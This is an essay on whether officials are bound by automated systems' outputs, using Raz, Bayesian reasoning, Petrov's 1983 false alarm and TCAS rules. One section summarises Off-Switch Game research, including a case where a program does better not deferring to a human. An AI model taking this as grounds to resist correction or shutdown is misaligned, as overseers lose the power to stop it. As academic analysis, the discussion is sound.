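The face-scanning app made a clear mistake when it gave officers in Oregon two names for one woman. Sorley's case involves at most a great mistake. Going without the allowance for a winter would be a serious loss to him, but Brandt would have to investigate to tell whether the register is wrong, because a stamped certificate does not make that obvious.

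#### What a good record can support

Suppose that the register search gets 500 of 50,000 applications wrong, that officers working without it would get 2,500 wrong, and that the search and the officers never err on the same application. The officers would then disagree with the search 3,000 times, and the search would be right in 2,500 of those cases. If the officers overrode it whenever they disagreed, they would get 2,500 applications wrong instead of 500.

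On Raz's test, this record can support the search's authority over the question of residence, including for the 500 wrong outputs. The fact that some of the 50,000 outputs must be wrong does not free Brandt from that authority, because this was already true when the agency compared the search with its officers.

But the search may do better than officers on some kinds of case and worse on others. Suppose that 300 of the applicants come from towns that send in their records late. The search gets 200 of these wrong, while officers reading certificates would get only 20 wrong. If the officers decide those 300 cases and leave the rest to the search, total errors fall from 500 to 320. The search then has no legitimate authority over applicants from late-reporting towns, however accurate it is elsewhere. The officers can apply this exception without redoing every case, since they need only the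 town's name to know when it applies. Brandt most needs to know whether Sorley's town sends in its records late.

The dependence thesis adds a condition on what the system takes into account. If its designers had set it to refuse more people whenever the budget ran short, it would be basing refusals partly on a reason that has nothing to do with how long anyone has lived in the country. Raz allows an authority to consider administrative needs to some extent, but its directives should rest mainly on the reasons that apply to the case.

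### Being right does not make anyone boss

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that knowing better does not by itself give someone authority. He replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, makes the same objection to Raz's normal justification thesis. A financial adviser may know far better than her client how much he ought to save. If he ignores her advice, he may be foolish, but he has not disobeyed anyone.

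Stephen Darwall, another critic of Raz, argues that the adviser lacks the standing to hold people accountable, which Star and Delmas report he considers part of having authority over them. Someone whose foot you are standing on can demand that you get off it and blame you if you refuse. That standing does not come from knowing more than you do, and Darwall concludes that no amount of superior knowledge could produce it. Hershovitz, in *The Role of Authority*, instead explains authority through roles such as teacher, parent or chef. Being able to do what an authority does is not enough to make you one, because somebody also has to justify the practice that contains the role.

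Star and Delmas side with Raz against what they take to be Darwall's strongest criticism. Raz's position is also more moderate than the slogan suggests, since he accepts that his two conditions of legitimacy may not always be sufficient and thinks there is a strong case that legitimate political authority requires effective power. So even on Raz's view, an excellent benefits calculator that a student wrote would probably have no authority over Brandt if no agency used it.

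Estlund's question is fairly simple to answer for software, because a program has no authority over anyone. Raz describes exercising authority as imposing a duty on people by expressing an intention to do so, and a register search has no such intention. If Brandt has a duty to act on the search's outputs, she owes it to the legislature or agency that told her to, and it is her superiors who can hold her to account. The agency's authority can then give effect to a wrong output, just as a court's authority gives effect to a wrong judgment.

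This also affects who must answer for a mistake. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority*, argues that when a subordinate obeys a binding command, responsibility for complying passes to the superior. A program cannot take on responsibility, so on Owens's view that responsibility could pass only to whoever gave the order to follow the output. If nobody with the power to give such an order has done so, it stays with Brandt.

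Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, argues that good results are not enough to justify using automated systems to exercise power over people. The power must serve justified ends, follow proper procedures, and be held by people entitled to use it. Otherwise it conflicts with individual freedom, people's standing as equals, and their ability to govern themselves together. He illustrates the conflict with self-government using Covid-19 contact-tracing apps. Apple and Google decided how phones would balance privacy against public health, and Lazar objects that this choice belonged to public health authorities, whether or not the companies chose well.

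A system that never made errors would meet only the first of Lazar's requirements. Sorley could still complain that nobody can explain the refusal or let him contest it. He could also complain if a software supplier, rather than the legislature, had decided that residence begins when a town hall's record reaches the register. These are strong reasons for an agency to change how it uses the system. They do not by themselves release Brandt from a legal duty to follow it, because officials can have legal duties even under arrangements that are hard to justify.

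### Whether an officer can know that a system has authority

Under Raz's theory, an authority needs a good record, and the people subject to it must also be able to form reliable beliefs about whether it is legitimate. Placani doubts that they often can, for three reasons.

One objection is that the normal justification thesis may give people a reason only to *act as if* an authority were legitimate. People can sensibly go along with someone to improve their chances of doing right without believing that he has a right to rule. This is less of a problem for an official than for Raz's theory, because her agency asks only that she comply.

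Another difficulty is that people may be unable to compare the value of getting a decision right with the value of making it themselves. This is a serious problem for an ordinary citizen choosing a career, but Brandt has no personal stake in making up her own mind about Sorley's residence. The comparison becomes hard for her only if the law gives the decision to an officer so that a person will make it.

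Placani's remaining reason is that the standard may be vague, so that nobody can settle whether following the authority improves matters. This problem is worst for systems that score something less definite than a date. An agency can check how often a register search is right, because people either lived somewhere or did not. How to show that a score for an elderly person's care needs was right is much less clear. Experts may disagree about the need, and a tool that matches most of their opinions may only repeat their errors.

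Opacity makes all this worse, though the kind of opacity matters. Brandt can trust a machine-learning model without understanding how it works, just as a nurse can rely on a thermometer without knowing how it is made. But she does need evidence of how often the model is right in cases like the one in front of her, compared with officers deciding without it. An agency could test this and publish the results even for a model that nobody can interpret. If it keeps the results secret, even a simple, intelligible program may have authority that its officers cannot recognise. Tests also go out of date when the agency retrains the model or changes its data.

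The director's assurance cannot replace such tests, because Brandt cannot learn the system's error rate from it, for Sorley's town or any other. A director who believed the assurance would have no reason to measure that rate.

### Correct or incorrect, binding or not

Correctness and bindingness vary separately, which gives four combinations:

| | Binding on the official | Not binding on the official |
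|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The law makes the register search conclusive, and Sorley has in fact lived in the country for only fourteen months. | A charity's online calculator rightly shows that Sorley qualifies, but the agency has no duty to follow it. |
| **Incorrect** | The law makes the search conclusive, and it has missed the seventeen months before a late record arrived. | The search is only advice to Brandt, and it has found a different Sorley. |

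Problems arise when an output is both incorrect and binding. An agency can have good reasons to accept some of these outputs, but it should not describe them as correct. If it does, it hides the need for a reviewer and tells Sorley that he is mistaken about his own life.

The argument that a system must be obeyed because it is never wrong assumes that officials have a duty to do whatever a correct source directs. The charity's calculator shows that there is no such general duty. Officials must, however, apply the law correctly, so if the system could not err about residence, and residence were all that mattered, Brandt would have a duty to reach the same result as the system. But that duty would come from the statute, and it would not hold if the output were false, whereas real authority would bind her even when the system was mistaken. And if the law let her waive the two-year rule for hardship,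 a perfect answer about residence would not settle whether she should waive it.

The fact that a system can be wrong does not show that officials may ignore it. That inference assumes that only an infallible source can bind, which would free everyone from every court, statute and employer. The legal philosopher Leslie Green argues in *Positivism and the Inseparability of Law and Morals* that law is by its nature morally fallible, so a source of duties that could never go wrong would be unlike any law people have known. The weaker premise that an output binds only when it is correct does not help either, because Brandt would have to decide each case herself before she knew whether she was bound, and the agency would be back to 2,500 errors. Even where an output does not bind her, discarding it unread would be careless, because a search that is right 99 times in 100 is good evidence.

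### One output and a whole record

The authority of a single output hardly depends on whether it is correct. If a valid rule makes the output binding, it binds even when it is wrong. The firmest exception is an output outside the task that the rule assigned to the system. There is probably a second exception for an output so clearly wrong that anyone can see the error without redoing the work, since courts and scholars in quite different traditions have recognized one. Brandt could not assume, however, that her own country's law does so.

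A system's whole record matters more than any single output. The legal rule may stay in force, however bad the record, until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. But on Raz's test, a system that does worse than the officers it directs has no legitimate authority over them. If wrong outputs become common enough and officials keep accepting them, then by Hart's point about the scorer, the agency is no longer really administering an allowance for residents.

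A bad record can therefore undermine a system's authority, although a good one cannot create it. How bad the record has to be depends on what the decision is for. Electronic line-calling in tennis and a rule that tells two aircraft which should climb are useful in large part because everyone follows one answer at once, so a fair number of imperfect answers may be tolerable. The decision on Sorley's heating allowance has little of that value, because nobody else needs to coordinate with his payment and a quick refusal is of no use to him if he qualified.

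## What an official should believe when the evidence contradicts the system

Even when an output binds Brandt, she has to form a view about whether it is correct so that she can decide whether to check it or send it to a reviewer. The register search and Sorley's certificate give her conflicting evidence. She can use probability theory to weigh the two, but this stops working once she is certain that the system is right.

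### A birth certificate against a flag

ICE officials have reportedly said that officers may ignore a birth certificate if the agency's face-scanning app identifies someone as an alien. To see how much a certificate can matter as evidence, suppose that officers check 10,000 people, 9,500 of them citizens, using a system that flags suspected non-citizens. It flags 495 of the 500 non-citizens (99%) and 95 of the citizens (1%). So 95 of the 590 flagged people, or about 16%, are citizens.

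The system is right about 99% of each group, but about 16% of the people it flags are citizens. Citizens outnumber non-citizens 19 to 1, so even a 1% error rate among citizens produces many wrong flags. Confusing the chance that a non-citizen will be flagged (99%) with the chance that a flagged person is a non-citizen (84%) is what lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

Now suppose 90% of citizens can show an officer a birth certificate, and so can 2% of non-citizens, who might be carrying a forgery or another person's certificate. Among the flagged people, an average of 85.5 citizens and 9.9 non-citizens can show one. A flagged person who shows a certificate therefore has only about a 10% chance of being a non-citizen.

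| Invented example | Citizens | Non-citizens | Chance of being a non-citizen | The same chance if the system never flagged a citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone checked | 9,500 | 500 | 5% | 5% |
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 84% | 100% |
| Flagged, shows a certificate | 85.5 | 9.9 | 10% | 100% |
| Flagged, shows no certificate | 9.5 | 485.1 | 98% | 100% |

This calculation uses *Bayes' rule*, the correct way to revise a probability given new evidence. The rule multiplies the initial odds that a claim is true by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The initial odds that a flagged person is a non-citizen are 495 to 95, or about 5.2 to 1. The likelihood ratio for a certificate is 2% divided by 90%, or 1/45. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 0.12 to 1, or a probability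 of 10%.

An officer who ignores birth certificates is therefore ignoring them in the group of flagged people who are mostly citizens.

This result assumes that wrongly flagged citizens are as likely as other citizens to have a certificate, but the system may tend to flag people whose paperwork is incomplete. If only half of the wrongly flagged citizens could show one, the chance that a flagged person with a certificate is a non-citizen would be 17%. The share of non-citizens in the group matters more. If half of the 10,000 were non-citizens, a flagged person with a certificate would have a 69% chance of being a non-citizen. To judge how far to trust a flag, an officer needs to know both the system's error rates and roughly what share of the people she is checking are non-citizens.

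If an officer believes the agency's declaration that the system never flags a citizen, she puts the odds that a flagged person is a non-citizen at 495 to 0. Only 2% of non-citizens can show a certificate, so seeing one reduces the 495 to 9.9, but the zero doesn't change and she is still 100% sure. A passport or a mother's testimony would make no difference. She has to conclude that a flagged person with a certificate is among that 2%, and that one with three documents is a non-citizen with three misleading documents. In fact, about nine in ten flagged people with certificates are citizens.

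### Cromwell's rule

To avoid this kind of certainty, the statistician Dennis Lindley recommended never giving a probability of zero to anything that could be true. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980), he pointed out that no evidence can raise a probability of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by something else. He exempted matters of logic and calculation, such as the millionth digit of pi. In a 2000 paper on the philosophy of statistics, he applied the rule to probabilities of 1, saying that a claim should have a probability of 1 only if it follows logically from what one knows or assumes.

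Lindley used the name *Cromwell's rule* for the principle of leaving some probability that a belief is wrong. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* explains that Oliver Cromwell wrote to the Church of Scotland in 1650, asking its leaders to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Statistics How To quotes Lindley's advice to leave a small probability, perhaps one in a million, "for the moon being made of green cheese". Otherwise, even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change your mind.

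Brandt can be certain that fourteen months is less than two years, but how long Sorley has lived in the country is a matter of fact, so Cromwell's rule applies to it. Even a mathematical proof that the search program meets its specification would not show that the town hall sent in its records on time.

A little doubt can make a large difference. Suppose that the officer in the invented example is 95% sure that the system never flags a citizen, and thinks there is a 5% chance that it wrongly flags 1% of them. When a flagged person shows her a birth certificate, the chance that he is a non-citizen falls from nearly 100% to 70%. Her confidence in the agency's claim falls as well, from 95% to 66%, because a flagged person with a certificate is more likely to turn up if the claim is false. A second document of the same strength would bring the chance that he is a non-citizen down to 5%, provided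 that it was independent of the first. (Two documents from the same forger would not be.)

Cromwell's rule requires some doubt but does not set the amount. If the agency claimed that the system wrongly flagged one citizen in a million, and the officer was certain of that figure, she would follow the rule and still be 99.9% sure that a flagged person with a certificate was a non-citizen. The error rate has to come from testing the system on people whose status is known from other evidence.

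Brandt's doubt should also depend on whether she can think of a plausible way for the output to be wrong. Lindley imagines a scientist who expects a random sequence of ones and zeros. If the digits alternate, the scientist should suspect that something other than chance is producing them. If the ones fall exactly on the prime-numbered places, the sequence is just as improbable, but the scientist has no sensible alternative explanation and can only conclude that something unusual has happened. Brandt can explain how the search result might be wrong, because town halls sometimes send their records late.

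Brandt can follow Cromwell's rule without worrying about every application. Lindley accepted that people can work with a simplified model that is very probably right, as long as they are ready to abandon it when unexpected data arrive. Brandt can therefore treat the search as correct for most applicants and still reconsider when one of them hands her a certificate. If the director gives an error zero probability, she cannot settle their disagreement by finding more evidence, because none would change his mind.

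### When a check is worth its cost

A probability alone does not settle what an officer should do, because one kind of mistake may be much worse than the other. Let *p* be the probability that the output is wrong. The average cost of each option is then:

- *Execute:* *p* × the loss from executing a wrong output.
- *Override:* (1 − *p*) × the loss from overriding a correct one.
- *Check:* *c*, the cost of finding out.

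In the invented example, *p* is 0.16 for a flagged person before anyone asks for a certificate. Suppose detaining a citizen is a loss of 20 and releasing a non-citizen is a loss of 5. Following the output then has an expected loss of 0.16 × 20 = 3.2, and overriding it has an expected loss of 0.84 × 5 = 4.2. If a check adds a loss of 1, checking is the best option.

With these losses, the officer should execute without checking only if *p* is below 5%, because above that level the expected loss from executing is greater than the loss from checking. She should override without checking only if *p* is above 80%, and check if *p* is in between. If she cannot check, she should execute when *p* is below 20% and override when it is above.

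This assumes that a check always reveals the truth, but asking for a birth certificate doesn't always do so. If the officer releases everyone who shows one and detains everyone else, she will release 9.9 non-citizens and detain 9.5 citizens out of every 590 people flagged. Those mistakes produce an average loss of 0.41 per flagged person. Adding 1 for the check gives 1.41, still less than half the loss from executing every output.

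Irreversible harm lowers the level of doubt at which an officer should stop and check. Suppose that executing the output means putting someone on a plane to a country from which he may never return, and that the loss from doing this to a citizen is 200 instead of 20. A check that involves a loss of 1 is now worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.5%. A flagged person with no certificate still has a 2% chance of being a citizen. That chance was too small to justify a further check when the loss was 20, but with a loss of 200, executing the output has an expected loss of 3.8, so the officer should look for other evidence.

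An override can do irreversible harm too, such as when a released prisoner kills someone. A large possible loss from overriding would raise the level of doubt needed to do it. Checking can also do harm while it goes on. A phone call to the town hall does Sorley no harm, but a two-month inquiry could leave him without heating for most of the winter. An officer can sometimes reduce the loss by choosing a reversible step, such as holding back a refusal letter for a day.

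If the officer believes that the system is infallible, *p* is zero. Zero times any loss is zero, so the expected loss from executing the output is zero, however terrible a mistake would be. The harm to a wrongly deported citizen therefore has no effect on her decision, and even a ten-second check is not worth making.

The officer cannot choose the losses to suit her own values. The law often fixes them roughly, for instance by requiring stronger proof for a criminal conviction than for a civil debt. If she has no power to override the system, she can use the same comparison to decide whether to escalate a case.

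### Whether an output should replace the officer's own evidence

So far, this section has treated the system's output as one piece of evidence to weigh with others. Some philosophers think this is the wrong way to treat an *epistemic authority*, a source so much better placed than you to answer a question that you have reason to believe its answer. Linda Zagzebski extends Raz's pre-emption thesis from actions to beliefs. She holds that an epistemic authority's belief replaces your other reasons for believing something and "is not simply added to them".

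McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, sets out Zagzebski's condition for relying on an authority in this way. You must judge conscientiously that you are more likely to form a belief that survives your own reflection if you believe what the authority believes than if you try to work the matter out yourself. According to *Epistemic Authority*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zagzebski allows that the authority could be an object or even a strategy, not only a person.

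McMyler doubts that everything Zagzebski describes should be called authority. One of her examples is following a group of people to a lecture because they seem to know where the room is. McMyler replies that the group has not told anyone to believe anything, and that exercising authority means performing an act of a kind people normally use to give others new reasons. A register search is not an act of that kind. But whatever one calls the search, Brandt still has to decide whether its result should replace the certificate in her reasoning.

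The main argument for pre-emption, like Raz's argument for accepting an authority's directives, is based on track records. If a source is right more often than you are, changing its answer for your own reasons replaces a more reliable verdict with a less reliable one. Raz also applies this argument to expert advice, which he thinks benefits people only if they let it pre-empt their own assessment of the evidence.

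Jennifer Lackey objects that pre-emption leaves people no way to reject an outrageous verdict. If an authority's view has replaced all your reasons on a subject, you have none left to help you recognise that the view is absurd. She is particularly concerned about people whose communities have taught them to trust a bad authority. Brandt could be in a similar position if everything she knew about the search came from a director who blamed every disagreement on the applicant. Lackey would prefer people to treat experts as advisers.

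Defenders of pre-emption reply that people can use other knowledge to decide whether someone is still an authority. If a doctor who has always been sensible tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient does not need medical training to stop trusting her. Thomas Grundmann, who defends a version of pre-emption, argues that laypeople can always use reasons from outside the expert's field. Brandt could therefore reject an output that Sorley had lived in the country for 400 years. But "fourteen months" is an ordinary answer, and the answer itself would give her no reason to look further.

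Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the dispute to software. He rejects what he calls "AI Preemptionism", the view that a reliable AI system's output should replace the user's own reasons. He argues that the usual objections to pre-emption are stronger for AI. Many AI systems lack the warning signs that a human expert can give when something is wrong, such as hesitation or bad reasons. Users who know a system has a good record may also assume it has already taken their own evidence into account.

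Lange prefers a *total-evidence view*, on which the output counts as a strong reason alongside the user's other reasons. By default, users should defer to a system that has proved more reliable than they are. They should withhold or reconsider that deference under any of four conditions, which apply to Brandt as follows:

- *Domain mismatch:* the question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system. The search may be good at finding the earliest entry in the register, but nobody has tested whether that entry shows when a person arrived.
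- *Undermined reliability:* there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, such as a run of wrong results from one late-reporting town.
- *Conflicting authority:* a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, as a tax database might if it showed Sorley working in the country two years ago.
- *Novel evidence:* the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, such as a paper certificate that nobody has entered in the register.

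These conditions are useful because an officer can apply them without understanding how the system works. But they give her no way to judge how much weight a reason deserves once she has found it. Almost any applicant can offer a fact the system did not consider, and most of those facts prove little. Lange's instruction to defer unless one of the conditions holds is also closer to pre-emption than the phrase "total evidence" suggests. Philosophers have not settled the matter. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) is partly about what duties people would still have towards those who know more than they do if pre-emption were false.

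### When weighing the evidence makes things worse

Pre-emptionists would reply to Lange that officers will be right less often if they weigh their own reasons against a better source. That depends on what reasons the officers have and how well they judge them.

In the invented example, an officer who follows every flag gets 95 of the 590 flagged people wrong. If she instead releases everyone who shows a birth certificate, she gets 19.4 wrong on average. She can improve on the system without being more reliable than it in general, as long as she has one piece of evidence that it lacks and that separates citizens from non-citizens well.

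Suppose another officer releases every flagged person who speaks the national language fluently, as 90% of citizens and 60% of non-citizens do. He releases 297 non-citizens and detains 9.5 citizens, so he gets 306.5 people wrong, more than three times as many as if he had followed every flag. He has given fluency far too much weight. It is new but weak evidence. Under Bayes' rule, it lowers the chance that a flagged person is a non-citizen only from 84% to 78%, so a fluent person who is flagged is still probably a non-citizen.

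The pre-emptionists' reply therefore holds when officers are bad at judging how strong their evidence is, or when the system has already used that evidence. Suppose Brandt notices that the register's first entry for Sorley dates from fourteen months ago. The search had already used that entry, so she would be too confident if she counted it as a second reason to believe the result.

Their reply fails when an officer has strong evidence that the system could not have used, and can recognise it as such. An agency can help by telling its officers what data the system uses and how often each kind of document turns out to be false. Without that information, Brandt has to guess whether the certificate is more like the birth certificate in the example or more like fluency.

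### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a Soviet command centre near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The officer in charge was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. He recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system rated the alert's reliability "highest", and that the protocol required him to base his decision on the computer's readouts. He rang the army's headquarters and reported a malfunction.

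Petrov was right that the alarm was false. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into a satellite's infrared sensors, which registered it as rocket exhaust. Petrov had reasoned that nobody would start a war with just five missiles. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, he also thought a surprise attack unlikely and knew that the new satellite system's reliability was in question, and a visual check of the satellite picture had not confirmed the launches. The BBC reports that radar operators had also told him they could see no missiles.

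The computer's task was to recognise launches from infrared signals, which could not show how the United States would choose to begin a nuclear war. Petrov's knowledge of that was novel evidence in Lange's sense, like the broken leg in the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of a fact that a statistical formula leaves out. Because he expected a real attack to be massive, a report of exactly five missiles was, by Bayes' rule, much more likely to come from a fault. He also had reason to doubt the system's reliability, and the radar operators disagreed with it.

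Petrov did not override the system in the strict sense. Podvig thinks the alarm had already gone up the chain of command automatically and that Petrov's assessment followed it to people with the power to act. Podvig also considers the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war somewhat exaggerated. Senior commanders would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway, and Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. At most, they would probably have sent a preliminary command that made a later launch possible.

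Petrov's success is weak evidence that officials should trust their own judgement over a warning. He told the BBC that he had thought the odds were 50-50, and someone who guesses at those odds will be right half the time. People remember him because he was right. The same reasoning might have looked like a refusal to believe his instruments if he had been wrong.

Other Soviet officers also doubted their equipment. In the mid-1970s, a fault sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and according to Podvig, all but one recognised it as a mistake. He attributes much of this scepticism to the operators' experience of frequent failures in the warning systems. Operators who expect false alarms will catch many of them, but they may also dismiss a true one. Because no real attack came, we don't know whether these officers would have done so.

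## When an institution should forbid officials to override

The Soviet officers who disbelieved false alarms were right each time. But a warning system needs one rule for every operator and every alarm, including the operator who one day disbelieves a true alarm. Similarly, Brandt's agency has to decide what all its officers, not only Sorley, may do when they think an output is wrong.

### The gap between making a rule and following it

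In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) saw nothing immoral in preferring a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand decisions to one that makes ten, even though anyone can point to the six injustices that remain. He argued that treating one of them as reason enough to change the procedure is like seeing a roll of double six and concluding that twelve is a more likely total than seven.

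Suppose an automated system makes six mistakes when officers must follow it. The agency then lets them override it. They catch four of the six mistakes but also replace eight correct outputs with wrong ones, so the total number of mistakes rises to ten. The agency would be right to withdraw the power to override, even though the officers who caught the four mistakes were right.

Schauer calls this the *asymmetry of authority*. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that an official should always do what she thinks best after considering every reason, including the value of having rules. It does not follow that the people who design her job should let her. They should also do what is best, and if they expect officials to make mistakes more often when free to act on their own judgment, they should deny them that freedom.

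In a reply, *The Gap*, Alexander (1991) describes a gap between what people have reason to do and what they have reason to make their rules require. It has two causes. Rule-makers are fallible, but they need their decisions to have some finality because the alternative is worse. People who follow rules are fallible too, and they often do better under blunt rules that are easy to follow and monitor, even though such rules give the wrong answer in some cases. Alexander argues that rule-makers may still deserve more trust than the people deciding cases, because they may have more expertise or better conditions for deciding. An agency that compares 50,000 results knows things that Brandt does not, but she has seen Sorley's certificate, which nobody at the agency had seen when they wrote the rule.

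Letting officers override the system only when its output is wrong would not help, because officers who mistake a correct output for a wrong one would override it as readily as officers who are right. Alexander likewise thinks a rule would have almost no value if it told people to follow it unless they had stronger reasons not to.

So even if Brandt really can see an error, a rule against overriding may still be a good one. She also can't rely on how sure she feels, since the officers who replaced eight correct outputs were presumably sure too. Schauer adds that an official may underestimate how often she is mistaken, and that the designers of her job can reasonably allow for this. Brandt has a stronger case if somebody else can check her reason, such as two different identity numbers in one file. The agency could write an exception for that, because officers who are wrong would seldom qualify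 for it.

Schauer and Alexander also disagree about what should happen to an official who breaks the rule and turns out to be right. Punishing her would deter others, but Schauer thinks most societies would find it hard to do. He suggests punishing only officials who turn out to be wrong, but severely enough that nobody breaks the rule without being nearly certain they are right. Alexander objects that too many officials might still mistakenly think they should break it, and that punishing an honest mistake is close to punishing someone without fault. He accepts the uncomfortable conclusion that an authority may be justified in punishing people who acted rightly.

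Alexander also lists self-deception and "myth-making about law's authority" as ways of dealing with the gap. Both make people feel more bound by a rule than they have reason to be. The claim that a system is infallible is a myth of this kind. It may well stop officers from overriding correct outputs, but officers who believe it have no reason to report wrong ones.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can close the gap. Hurd (2018), in *Larry Alexander and “the Gap”*, gives reasons to think it might yet be possible. Alexander (2026), in *A Wonderful Professional Relationship Surpassed Only by a Personal One*, looks back on his articles with Schauer and considers the issues in them still unresolved.

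Schauer also has an argument for strict rules that does not depend on error rates. Even if Congress could improve the US Constitution by rewriting it, that would not entitle Congress to do so. If every official could revise the rules, final authority would belong to whoever handled the case last, such as the police officer on the street. This is a good reason to stop Brandt from replacing the two-year rule with one she prefers, but a much weaker reason to stop her from correcting a date, because the legislature's rule is about how long Sorley has actually lived in the country.

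### What an override is worth

Schauer's comparison of six mistakes with ten treats all mistakes as equally bad. A model from AI safety research makes it possible to weigh them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a machine that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait while a human decides whether to let it act. Acting is worth *U* to the human, but the machine does not know *U*. Switching off is worth zero. A rational human lets the machine act when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of whichever is larger, *U* or zero, which is never less than the average of *U* (the value of acting at once) or zero (the value of switching off). A machine that wants what the human wants therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, provided that it is uncertain about *U* and the human is reasonably rational.

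An agency can use the same calculation to decide whether officers may override. Suppose an output has a 0.9 probability of being correct. Executing it is worth +10 if it is correct and −40 if it is wrong, and stopping it is worth zero.

- *Always executing* yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 per case.
- *A perfect overseer* stops only the wrong outputs, which yields 0.9 × 10 = 9.
- *An overseer who errs at rate e* in both kinds of case yields 9(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 9 − 13*e*.

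The fallible overseer is better than no override only if *e* is below 4/13, or about 0.31.

Suppose officers err 20% of the time. In 1,000 cases they block 180 of the 900 correct outputs and 80 of the 100 wrong ones, so more than two-thirds of their overrides are mistakes. They also let 20 wrong outputs through, which makes 200 mistakes, twice as many as if they had executed every output. By Schauer's count, the agency should forbid overriding. But the average value per case is 6.4 with overriding and 5 without it, because blocking a wrong output adds 40 and blocking a correct one subtracts only 10.

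Officers may also be better at avoiding one kind of error than the other. If they block a share *f* of the correct outputs and let through a share *m* of the wrong ones, the value is 9 − 9*f* − 4*m*. An officer who approves everything scores 5, the same as if she had no power to override. One who catches every wrong output but also blocks half the correct ones scores only 4.5. In this example, a one-point rise in *f* lowers the value more than twice as much as a one-point rise in *m*, because there are many more correct outputs than wrong ones. An agency therefore has to worry at least as much about officers who see errors that aren't there as about officers who miss real ones.

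The better the system, the better its overseers have to be:

| System's error rate | Always executing | Perfect overseer | An override helps only if overseers err less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 9 | 31% of the time |
| 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.95 | 9.99 | 0.4% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | Never helps |

If the system never errs, even a perfect overseer cannot improve its decisions, and any fallible one will make them worse. The director of Brandt's agency therefore has a valid argument for abolishing the override, but it depends entirely on the claim that the system is infallible. If the real error rate is 10%, abolishing the override could leave the agency worse off by as much as 4 per case.

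The override also helps to test that claim if somebody reviews the cases where officers use it. Suppose the director is 95% sure the system never errs, and thinks it otherwise errs in 10% of cases. The officers err in 5% of cases. Allowing overrides then loses 0.5 per case if the claim is true and gains 3.35 if it is false. For a single case, the director should forbid overrides, because the expected loss is about 0.48 and the expected gain is only about 0.17.

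With 10,000 cases to come, the director should instead allow overrides in the first 1,000 and have each one reviewed. This trial has an expected cost of about 310, before paying the reviewers. If the claim is false, the reviewers will find dozens of real errors, and keeping the override for the other 9,000 cases will gain about 30,000. A 5% chance of that is worth about 1,500, so the trial is worth running.

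Agencies could also test a system by having independent staff check a random sample of its outputs. This would give a better estimate of the error rate than overrides do, because officers do not choose at random which outputs to override. But a small sample can easily miss errors confined to one late-reporting town, which the officers who handle that town's certificates might notice.

Later work has changed the model's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a machine has less reason to defer if it knows that the human is irrational and is too certain of what the human wants. A machine that is too uncertain waits so often that it is little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the human send the machine a message and concludes that the human has no incentive to lie in it.

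The most relevant extension for Brandt is *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), in which each side has information the other lacks. In one example, a person who knows which version of the operating system is running asks a program to delete some files, but only the program has information about which version the deletion code will work on. Even if the person is perfectly rational, it can be best for the program not to defer, because the person would be deciding without the program's information. Brandt has the certificate but may not know which records the search used. If officers in her position override badly, the agency might do better to show them those records than to take away their power to override.

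### Why pilots must obey a fallible system

Aviation has one of the strictest duties to follow a machine. TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (regulators also call such systems ACAS), is an onboard device that detects nearby aircraft from their radio signals, without help from the ground. If a collision threatens, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft receive one, the instructions are coordinated so that one climbs while the other descends.

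On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the German accident investigators' report (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004), a single controller in Zurich was working at two desks while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the telephone lines and, without his knowledge, the visual conflict warning on his radar. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to ring him, but could not get through.

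The Zurich controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilot obeyed. The Tupolev's crew was already descending and continued, although a copilot twice pointed out the instruction to climb. The controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions, repeated his own. Both aircraft kept descending and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

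According to the BFU, the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The investigators counted such contradictory rules among the causes and recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller told them.

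That is now the law in Europe. *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, as published by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

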